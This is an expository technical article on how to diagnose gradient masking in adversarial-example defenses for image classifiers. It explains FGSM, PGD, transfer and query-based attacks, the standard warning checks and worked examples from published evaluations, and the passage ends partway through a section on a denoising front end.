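# Diagnostic tests that reveal gradient masking in a defense

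## Gradient masking and the logic of testing for it

Gradient masking occurs when a machine learning model's gradients do not help an attacker find inputs that fool the model, although such inputs exist. A gradient shows how fast the model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and most strong attacks follow it. When the gradient is useless, those attacks fail, and the model gets a high score for robustness even though it may be as easy to fool as any other. Researchers have developed diagnostic tests that expose this false robustness, or at least raise suspicion of it. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, because the size of a change to an image is easy to measure.

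### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed, within an allowed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which a changed version $x'$ of a natural input $x$ is adversarial if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. Here $D$ is a distance measure and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. In most image work $D$ is the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale, which leaves the picture looking the same to a person.

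Why such small changes are enough is easiest to see in a linear model, which is where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began. Suppose the model multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$ and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. That shift grows with the number of inputs while no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. They suspected that neural networks are linear enough for the same trick to work, and turned it into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

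$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $y$ is the correct label. The attack computes one gradient and takes one full-size step. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

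FGSM buys speed at the cost of strength, a point that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. The usual stronger attack is projected gradient descent, PGD, which takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and brings the result back inside the budget after each one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with $S$ for the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ for the step that brings the input back:

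$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Attackers often run PGD repeatedly from random starting points within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues did this from 100,000 starting points for each of a few images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence about the networks they tested, but it may not apply to a defense built differently. Even for their own networks, they conceded that PGD might have missed isolated inputs with much higher loss.

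FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which means the attacker may use the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model at all. One kind of black-box attack, the transfer attack, computes adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate, and then tries them on the target, where they often work.

### How gradients become useless

The term gradient masking comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applied it to defenses that leave a model without useful gradients, for instance by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. A gradient can be useless because it is tiny, points the wrong way or is too noisy to follow. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists roughly the same causes and adds that they can arise without the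 defender intending them. It also shows that masking affects more than attacks, since it inflates CLEVER, a score for how large a change a model can withstand.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports an experiment that shows the difference between masking and robustness. A network was trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked with a budget of 0.3. FGSM run directly on the network succeeded on 10.12% of inputs, while FGSM examples made on a surrogate and transferred to the network succeeded on 38.54%. Adversarial examples therefore existed that the network's own gradients did not lead to. When the training budget was 0.3 instead, the transferred attack at 0.3 succeeded on only 1.31% of inputs. The same defense thus produced masking at one training budget and what looks like real resistance, to this attack at this budget, at the other.

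Networks can learn to mask their gradients in training, as this one did. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking caused by a defense's design, and found that seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses they examined relied on it. A defense shatters its gradients when it includes an operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding pixels to a few levels. It makes them random when it draws new random numbers each time it classifies an image. The gradients may also vanish or explode during backpropagation if the defense passes the input through a long loop of network evaluations.

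Two of their remedies recur throughout the literature. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) leaves a troublesome layer unchanged when computing the prediction but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws of the defense's randomness and follows the average.

Neither remedy has eliminated masking. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey by a single independent researcher, reports a 2025 finding that TRADES, a widely used form of training on adversarial examples, masks gradients under certain settings. It also reports a 2025 finding that earlier tests of defenses that clean images with a diffusion model had used incorrect gradients.

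### Why a failed attack is ambiguous

The standard measure of a defense is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose PGD fools a classifier on 20 of 100 images. The measured robust accuracy is 80% whether the other 80 images have no adversarial examples within the budget or have some that PGD missed.

Write $R(\epsilon)$ for the share of images that the model gets right everywhere within the budget, and $R_a(\epsilon)$ for the share it still gets right after some attack $a$. Whenever $a$ succeeds on an image, that image has an adversarial example, so

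$$R(\epsilon) \le R_a(\epsilon).$$

The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, $R(\epsilon)$. The gap between them is the share of images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack finds none. Gradient masking widens this gap without changing $R(\epsilon)$.

Computing $R(\epsilon)$ exactly requires searching the whole region around every image, which is usually intractable. Random trials are a poor substitute because an attacker deliberately searches for rare failures that random trials would probably miss. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, but only for the images it covers.

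Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the evaluator counts an image as broken when any of the attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each fool the model on 30 of 100 images, with no overlap, each alone suggests a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they show that it is at most 40%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to take the worst result for each input before averaging. Even then, as Athalye and colleagues describe, the defender has to show that no attack works, while a single working attack refutes the defense.

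### The five checks

Since nobody can measure $R(\epsilon)$ directly, evaluators test the attack instead. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

1. Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. An unbounded attack, which may change the input without limit, falls short of 100% success.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
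5. A larger perturbation budget brings no more success.

They cautioned that these behaviours "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients". They drew the list from a study of particular defenses and did not claim to have derived it from a theory of how gradients fail.

Each check tests a condition that a near-optimal attack must satisfy. More freedom can't make the best available attack worse, because an attacker who may take many steps could still take one big step and stop, and an attacker who holds the weights could ignore them and run the black-box attack. Likewise, any change that fits inside a budget of 4/255 also fits inside 8/255. An attacker without limits can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Even a budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to turn every picture uniform grey, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes when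 it applies these checks to published defenses. And if random sampling finds an adversarial example, a near-optimal attack on that image would have found one too.

The argument behind the budget check rules out only a fall in the success rate as the budget grows. A flat stretch could be genuine if no more images become vulnerable between two nearby budgets. Athalye and colleagues therefore expect a significantly larger budget to produce significantly more success, which is reasonable for image classifiers but not guaranteed.

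These guarantees hold only for the best attack of each kind, so ten steps of PGD with default settings may not beat a well-tuned black-box attack with 100,000 queries. When an attack that should be stronger does worse, that particular attack has failed.

### Reading a violation

A violation therefore proves that the attack was suboptimal and that the robust accuracy it produced is too high. Masking is a common cause, but bad attack settings can also produce a violation. For example, if PGD starts from the original image and takes ten steps of 0.5/255, it can't move any pixel by more than 5/255. With a budget of 8/255, it never reaches the edge of the budget, while FGSM gets there in one step. FGSM could easily be the stronger attack in this case, even on an ordinary network with good gradients.

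In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) wrote that when an iterative attack does worse than a single-step one, the iterative attack is often incorrect. He suggested plotting the loss over the run and trying a smaller step size, and only then raised the possibility that the model obfuscates its gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still lists gradient masking and weak attack configuration as separate pitfalls.

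The 2019 guidelines, which superseded that advice, added much of what an evaluator needs to tell the two apart. The simplest added test is to double the number of iterations. If the success rate goes up, the attack had not converged and its settings are at fault. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or the larger ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues say white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, though they cite a case that needed a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

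Other additions work as controls. The evaluator runs the attack on a similar model without the defense, or tries a new attack on a deliberately broken model. An attack that fails there is faulty, regardless of the defense. For a randomized defense, the evaluator fixes the randomness and confirms that the attack succeeds. The guidelines also call for a curve of accuracy against budget that extends until every attack succeeds, and for at least 10,000 draws of random noise per image. The attacks should include at least one that uses no gradients, one that uses only the predicted label, and a transfer attack from a surrogate as close to the target as possible. If a black-box attack succeeds on images that the white-box attack missed, the evaluator should examine those images to find out why.

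If a gradient-free attack still outperforms gradient-based attacks after all this, Carlini and colleagues count it as strong evidence of masking. Even then, the finding is about how the defense was evaluated. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense. They declined to call the underlying techniques worthless and said their aim was to judge whether each original evaluation was appropriate.

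### Reading a pass

Finding no violation proves less than finding one. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some completely ineffective defenses would meet every item. They add that some of the strongest defenses of the time, including the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, did not.

Comparing two attacks is informative only if both are competent. A weak transfer attack will do worse than almost any white-box attack, so a defense with masked gradients can still pass the check. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector called EMS-YOLO, argues against masking partly by noting that transfer attacks had no effect while white-box attacks had a large one. This is some evidence against masking, and the paper gives other signs that the gradients are informative. But it includes no black-box attack that queries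 the detector, and it leaves the full AutoAttack suite, a standard ensemble of three gradient-based attacks and one black-box attack, to future work.

How much a pass can leave open shows in numbers from Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. Their defense, A3, is a small module that rescales a network's internal signals, and they built it from differentiable operations specifically to avoid obfuscated gradients. They added it to an adversarially trained classifier and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

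| Attack | Without A3 | With A3 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.96% | 62.43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% |

Both columns pass the single-step check, since accuracy falls steadily from FGSM to the longest PGD run. But 100-step PGD overstates robust accuracy by at least 9.7 points with A3 and at least 3.2 points without it. As a result, the module's measured gain is 9.5 points under PGD but 3 under AutoAttack. PGD therefore misses more successful attacks on the defended network than on the plain one, and the single-step check doesn't detect this. The difference doesn't establish that A3 masks gradients, because AutoAttack may simply use loss functions that suit this network better.

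## Single-step attacks that beat iterative attacks

FGSM takes a single step, so it works only if the direction that raises the loss near the image still leads to a high loss at the edge of the perturbation budget. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can change direction when the loss surface curves. On an ordinary network, even one extra gradient step can make the attack much stronger. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that on an undefended ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, one full-size step produced an error rate of 69.6%, and two half-size steps produced 86.3%.

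According to Athalye and colleagues, an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step attack has probably become stuck at a local minimum.

### How short steps get trapped

Suppose we change an image in one fixed direction and track the classification margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model misclassifies the image when the margin is negative. The margin starts at 1, falls to 0.6 at distance 0.2, rises to 0.9 at distance 0.4, and falls to -0.3 at distance 1.0, changing linearly between those points. With a budget of 1, every point beyond distance 0.85 is an adversarial example.

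At the original image, the margin falls as distance increases, so FGSM steps the full budget to a distance of 1.0. The margin there is -0.3, so the attack succeeds.

PGD with steps of 0.1 starts in the same direction. It reaches 0.1 (margin 0.8) and then 0.2 (margin 0.6), the bottom of the dip. Its next step depends on which of the two slopes the software returns at the corner. It moves either back to 0.1 or on to 0.3, where the margin is 0.75, and either way the following step returns it to 0.2. However long it runs, the margin never falls below 0.6, so the evaluator counts the image as robust.

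FGSM gets past the bump by luck, because its step uses no information about the far side. If the second fall in the margin had been shallower, both attacks would have failed. So this kind of reversal needs a gradient that points roughly the right way at the image and an obstacle further along that direction.

The example also shows which repairs help. Doubling the number of steps changes nothing, so the attack passes the usual convergence test even though it has converged to the wrong place. Smaller steps only make PGD settle closer to 0.2. Steps of 0.5 clear the bump, landing first at 0.5 and then at 1.0. A random starting point between 0 and 1 falls beyond the bump 60% of the time, and from there PGD moves to the edge of the budget. Ten random starts would all fail about once in 10,000 tries. Nobody can work out such odds for a real image with thousands of pixels, but the example shows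 why evaluators vary the starting point and the step size as well as the number of steps.

### What single-step training does to the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues studied networks that had trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. The training minimises the loss on whatever that attack produces, and there are two ways to get this loss down. The network can become robust, so that no point within the budget has a high loss. Or it can bend its loss surface so that the attack picks poor points:

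$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)$$

The left side is the loss at the point FGSM chooses, and the right side is the highest loss available. They called the second outcome a degenerate minimum because it satisfies the training objective without providing the intended robustness.

The main evidence in "Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" comes from an Inception v3 network trained on single-step adversarial examples. The attack was Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely. The loss reached by an iterative attack stood in for the unknown maximum. On 1,000 test images, Step-LL reached 19% of that loss on a standard Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02.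 The average size of the gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat loss surface can't be the explanation. Loss plots showed sharp curvature right beside the image.

If the misleading region is that small, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an attack that does this, R+FGSM, which spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

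$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

$\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is random noise drawn separately for each pixel. The attack still computes only one gradient. They ran the Step-LL version on 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/256, half of it for the random step. The error rates below include the roughly 20% of images that these networks misclassify without any attack.

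| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The attacks in the last two columns differ only in their first half-step, which is random in one and follows the gradient in the other. On the trained Inception v3, the attack with the random half-step did better by 6.5 points, so the model's gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction.

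The ordinary check would have missed this network's demonstrably bad gradients, because one gradient step gives 26.6% and two give 58.3%, the order expected without masking. Only the version with the random step shows a reversal, and even it doesn't flag the trained Inception ResNet v2, whose loss ratio had fallen almost as far, from 17% to 8%. The masking in these networks is nearly the opposite of the trap in the worked example, where the first gradient is good and later ones mislead. Here the first gradient is bad, which hurts FGSM most.

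On MNIST, adding the random step also raised the error rate for four of five networks trained on FGSM examples, in one case from 4.3% to 40.6%. The fifth network's error rate fell slightly, from 11.6% to 11.1%. It had the same architecture as the network that started at 4.3%, plus a layer that randomly dropped input pixels during training. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the dropped pixels made the training attacks more varied, and so harder for the network to weaken without becoming robust.

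Networks can also learn to resist R+FGSM, despite its random step, without becoming robust to iterative attacks. An MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) later reported a similar failure on CIFAR-10. Adding a random step raised the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. The paper attributes the improvement to a smaller average perturbation, which makes a linear approximation of the loss more accurate. R+FGSM is therefore a poor diagnostic for a network that trained on it.

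### Other causes of a reversal

An iterative attack may also lose because it is badly configured, for instance with steps too few or too short to reach the edge of the budget $\epsilon$. Reaching the edge in $k$ steps of size $\alpha$ requires $\alpha \ge \epsilon/k$, and an attack that changes direction along the way needs larger steps. In 2018, Carlini recommended starting with 1,000 iterations, reasoning that any realistic attacker who could run 10 or 100 could also run 1,000. He noted that the number required grows with the budget and shrinks as the steps get longer. He also advised using at least ten random starting points.

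If the steps are too long, the attack overshoots, jumps back and forth across the allowed region, and may end somewhere worse than a point it visited earlier. Keeping the best point from the whole run avoids scoring a worse final point. An evaluator could also add FGSM's output to the candidates, so that the iterative attack never does worse than FGSM. That is sensible for reporting robust accuracy, but comparing the two attacks would then no longer reveal gradient masking, so the evaluator has to compare them first.

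Some attack code multiplies the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, each entry of the gradient may be around $10^{-6}$. A hundred raw steps with a step size of 0.1 then move a pixel by 0.00001, while FGSM moves it by the full 8/255, or about 0.03. FGSM easily outperforms the iterative attack in this case, even though the gradient may point in a useful direction. Taking the sign solves the problem unless the computer has rounded the gradient to exactly zero. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found such zeros in three convolutional networks that classify ballot bubbles as blank or marked. PGD and two other iterative attacks failed on these undefended networks but worked after the researchers changed the loss function.

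A plot of the loss at each step helps tell these cases apart. The attacker tries to raise the loss, so when the attack is working properly, the curve mostly climbs and then levels off.

| Likely cause | Loss over the run | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | Still climbing at the end | More steps |
| Steps too long | Large swings up and down | Shorter steps; keep the best point |
| Raw, tiny gradients | Almost flat, rising very slowly | Step by the sign of the gradient |
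| Gradient exactly zero | Flat from the first step | Another loss function, or BPDA |
| Trap near the image | Climbs, then levels off below FGSM's loss | Random restarts; longer steps |

Only the last two rows suggest masking, and the ballot networks show that a zero gradient may come from arithmetic rather than from a defense. The shapes also overlap in practice, so identifying the cause requires testing what removes the reversal. If more steps or a different step size restores the expected order, the attack's settings caused the reversal. If the reversal persists after those changes and many restarts, masking becomes the better explanation.

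A reversal can also come from a bug, as it did with SABRE, a defense published at a leading security conference in 2024. SABRE filters an input before passing it to a classifier. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) points out that SABRE's robust accuracy was higher under 100-step PGD than under FGSM. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. The filter was already differentiable, but the evaluation code wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced a useful gradient with a poor one. When Carlini changed one line to remove the wrapper, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to 0%.

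SABRE's developers replied that iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks only if they stop changing an input once the model misclassifies it, which standard implementations don't do. They are right that a run can pass through an adversarial example and end on an input the model classifies correctly. But this doesn't justify the original result, because Carlini's repair worked with the developers' own attack code. In a later release of SABRE, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, so that the attack moved against the gradient, and accuracy dropped to 4%. He didn't establish why the gradients pointed backwards. When accuracy rises with the number of steps, testing for this problem by reversing the sign takes only one more run.

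The check doesn't apply to transferred examples. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a malware detector built from decision trees with examples computed on a neural network. FGSM beat ten-step PGD at every budget, with success rates of 52.9% and 43.7% at a budget of 0.15, for example. This result can't show whether the detector masks gradients, since neither attack used a gradient from it. Alevcan and colleagues think that PGD overfits the surrogate. Their figures don't really support this, because PGD did no better than FGSM on the surrogate. Dividing each success rate by the matching transferability score gives about 66% success there for both attacks at every budget. PGD's perturbations were also about 21% smaller on average, which could account for some of the difference.

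### Masking that leaves the order intact

FGSM does not beat PGD when the gradient misleads both equally, and the clearest example is a gradient of zero. Both attacks then return the image they started from, or a random point near it, so they succeed about equally often. SABRE's third release rounded its inputs to a few levels, which made the gradient zero everywhere. The defense appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Carlini left out the rounding while the attack ran and showed that the true figure was 0%.

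Defense papers nevertheless cite iterative attacks beating single-step attacks as evidence that their gradients are sound. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports 76.81% accuracy under one step of PGD and 44.83% under 40 steps, and counts this as passing the check. One PGD step is equivalent to FGSM only if the step size equals the full perturbation budget. A smaller step weakens the single-step attack, which makes the check very hard to fail.

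A gap of 32 points could even be a bad sign. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes adding to the five checks a rule that there should be no large difference between a reasonable single-step attack and stronger ones, because a large difference means the gradient at the image was of little use. The rule would catch the trained Inception v3, where the second gradient step more than doubled the error rate.

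It is harder to say how large a gap is too large, and the raw gap can hide masking. For Inception ResNet v2, the gap in error rate between one gradient step and two was 19.2 points before single-step training and 20.2 after. After subtracting the errors each network makes without an attack (19.6% for the standard network and 19.8% for the trained one), one step caused about 62% as many errors as two steps on the standard network but only about 7% as many on the trained one, which reveals the masking.

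Defenders can also compare a network with its earlier state. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked a network through FGSM training on CIFAR-10. FGSM and PGD examples raised the loss by similar amounts at first, but the two losses separated as masking set in. In *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020), accuracy under PGD fell suddenly during FGSM training, just as the curvature of the loss rose sharply. FGSM never becomes stronger than PGD during this process, so an evaluator who only checks whether FGSM beats PGD on the finished network would miss the masking.

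## Transfer and black-box attacks that beat white-box attacks

Because a white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, including a transfer attack, the set of black-box attacks $\mathcal{B}$ is a subset of the set of white-box attacks $\mathcal{W}$, and

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{W}} R_a(\epsilon) \le \min_{a \in \mathcal{B}} R_a(\epsilon).$$

If PGD leaves a robust accuracy of 80% and a black-box attack leaves 50%, PGD has missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images.

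Athalye and colleagues credit the observation behind this check to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. That paper tested networks trained with FGSM examples, using two FGSM attacks that had the same budget and differed only in whether the gradient came from the target or from a surrogate. A bad step size or too few steps therefore can't explain why the surrogate's gradient would work better. On the network trained at 0.15, the transferred attack succeeded more often than the white-box attack at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, by 71.25% to 43.29% at 0.4. On the network trained at 0.3, the white-box attack did better at a budget of 0.4, by 29.56% to 10.30%. At 0.3 the transferred attack led by only 0.4 percentage points, which is weak evidence because both attacks almost always failed.

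### Transferring examples from a surrogate

The attacker in that work had neither the target's training data nor its confidence scores, only its labels. The attack begins with a small set of images, such as ten of each digit. The attacker asks the target to label them and trains a surrogate on the answers. Each image $x$ then yields a new one,

$$x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{y}(x)\big),$$

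where $y$ is the label the target gave, $F_y$ is the surrogate's output for that label, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so their labels help to locate the target's decision boundaries. The attacker labels them, retrains and repeats.

The substitute model's training set doubles every round, so ten rounds starting from 100 images take 102,400 queries. Adding only 400 images per round after the third reduces this to 3,600. With 800 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded 96.19% of the time against a digit classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% of the time against one hosted by Google.

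People testing their own defense have the training data and need not limit their queries. Carlini and colleagues advise them to train the surrogate on the same data. The undefended version of the target is a good first surrogate because gradient attacks work reliably on it. Carlini and colleagues also recommend using a strong adversarially trained network as a surrogate, and examples that fool several surrogates at once.

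Defensive distillation, an early defense that leaves a network with very small gradients around its training images, shows why a transfer attack can beat a white-box attack. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* found that FGSM failed when run directly on distilled networks, but succeeded at every distillation setting tried when the adversarial examples were computed on a surrogate. The surrogate had learned similar decision boundaries without the small gradients. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) generalized from such results that a transfer attack can evade any defense that masks gradients without correcting the model's errors. That claim is too strong because it assumes that the surrogate and the target make the same errors.

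### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attack that queries the target directly avoids this assumption. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method from 1992. Let $f$ be the classification margin, which the attacker wants to push below zero. At each step, the attacker draws $n$ random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and computes

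$$g_i = \frac{f(x_t + \delta v_i) - f(x_t - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i^{-1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the trial perturbation, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget. The inverse $v_i^{-1}$ is elementwise, so it equals $v_i$ when the entries are $\pm 1$.

Suppose $f$ is a linear function of two pixels with gradient $(3, -1)$. Along the vector $(1, 1)$, the slope is 2, so the gradient estimate is $(2, 2)$. Along $(1, -1)$, the slope is 4, so the estimate is $(4, -4)$. The two estimates average to $(3, -1)$, the true gradient.

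Because SPSA uses a finite perturbation size $\delta$, it can succeed where the true gradient is useless. A defense that rounds pixels has a zero gradient almost everywhere, but a trial perturbation pushes some pixels past a rounding threshold, which changes the margin.

SPSA needs many queries because each estimate mixes the slopes of all the pixel values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. If the margin were linear and every value mattered equally, an average over 100 random vectors would get the sign of a given gradient entry right only about 57% of the time. With 8,192 vectors, this rises to about 95%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran SPSA with a batch of 8,192 for 40 iterations, or at least 327,680 queries for an image on which the attack never stops early. Carlini and colleagues also warn that SPSA has many settings that are hard to tune.

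Uesato and colleagues re-examined four defenses that had kept some accuracy under transfer attacks. They used SPSA on the defenses that blocked gradients and ran gradient-based attacks on the whole defended model for the others.

| Defense | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
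| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | Gradient descent on the average loss |

Transfer attacks can fail against a defense that masks gradients. PixelDefend's gradients vanish in a long optimisation loop, which masks them, yet it kept 75% accuracy on FGSM examples made on the undefended network.

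### Random search and label-only attacks

Square uses no gradient, not even an estimated one. It picks a square region at a random position in the image, changes the pixels there by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and keeps the change if the model's scores show that it helped. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the changes are roughly at the edge of the budget from the start. Small bumps in the loss near the image, which can trap PGD, therefore matter much less. In *Square Attack* (2019), the black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per image, far fewer than a large SPSA run. *RobustBlack* reports that Square's performance varies with the network and dataset, and that random search may be inefficient when the attacker wants one particular wrong class.

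*Square Attack* also shows that a defense can fail the black-box check and still be fairly robust. On robust MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, Square did better than the white-box attacks published up to then. One of these networks, trained with TRADES, was less robust than the earlier evaluation had reported, but it still had 92.58% robust accuracy against Square.

SPSA and Square both need confidence scores, so a defense can disable them by hiding or thresholding the scores. If every query returns the same score, neither attack can identify which changes help. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only the predicted label. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and proposes random moves towards the original image, rejecting any that make the model classify the input correctly. It found adversarial examples for distilled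 networks on which FGSM failed. Carlini and colleagues note that its perturbations are often about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but that it needs many more queries.

| Attack | What it needs | Main cost | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A surrogate | Training the surrogate | The surrogate and target make different errors |
| SPSA | Confidence scores | Often hundreds of thousands of queries per image | Randomized models; badly chosen settings |
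| Square | Confidence scores | Around 10,000 queries per image | Randomized models |
| Boundary Attack | The predicted label | More queries than score-based attacks | Small query budgets; randomized models |

### Counting the images that only the black-box attack breaks

Comparing average success rates can hide a failure of the white-box attack. Suppose PGD breaks 60 of 100 images and Square, a black-box attack, breaks 50, including 15 that PGD missed. PGD has the higher success rate, as a white-box attack should, but the 40% robust accuracy it gives is at least 15 points too high. It is more useful to count the images that only the black-box attack breaks. Carlini and colleagues say there should be very few.

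Uesato and colleagues ran both PGD and SPSA against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They called this far from conclusive, but it fits the view that PGD works well on such networks.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* compared the final margins that SPSA and PGD reached on each image. The margins were usually close, and SPSA's was rarely lower. Accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. Margins also give information about images that neither attack breaks. If SPSA kept getting much closer to the decision boundary than PGD, that would be a warning even if SPSA broke no images that PGD failed to break.

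It is normal for Square to break a few images that PGD misses, since two PGD runs with different random starting points also break slightly different sets of images. A second PGD run gives a baseline for how many to expect. If Square breaks 40 images that the first PGD run missed and the second PGD run breaks 35 new ones, PGD probably needed more restarts. If the second run breaks no new images, a problem with the gradient is the most likely cause.

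AutoAttack also produces a version of this count. When an evaluator records accuracy after each stage, with Square last, the final drop is the share of images on which Square succeeded after the gradient-based attacks had failed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack, flags an evaluation as potentially unreliable when Square lowers accuracy clearly below the level the gradient-based attacks reached.

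A low count does not rule out gradient masking, because both attacks may fail on the same images, for instance if they optimise the same badly chosen loss.

### A differentiable front end that defeats PGD

The black-box comparison is most valuable when nothing in a defense's design suggests masking. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) describe such a defense in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch with a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients pass through a network.

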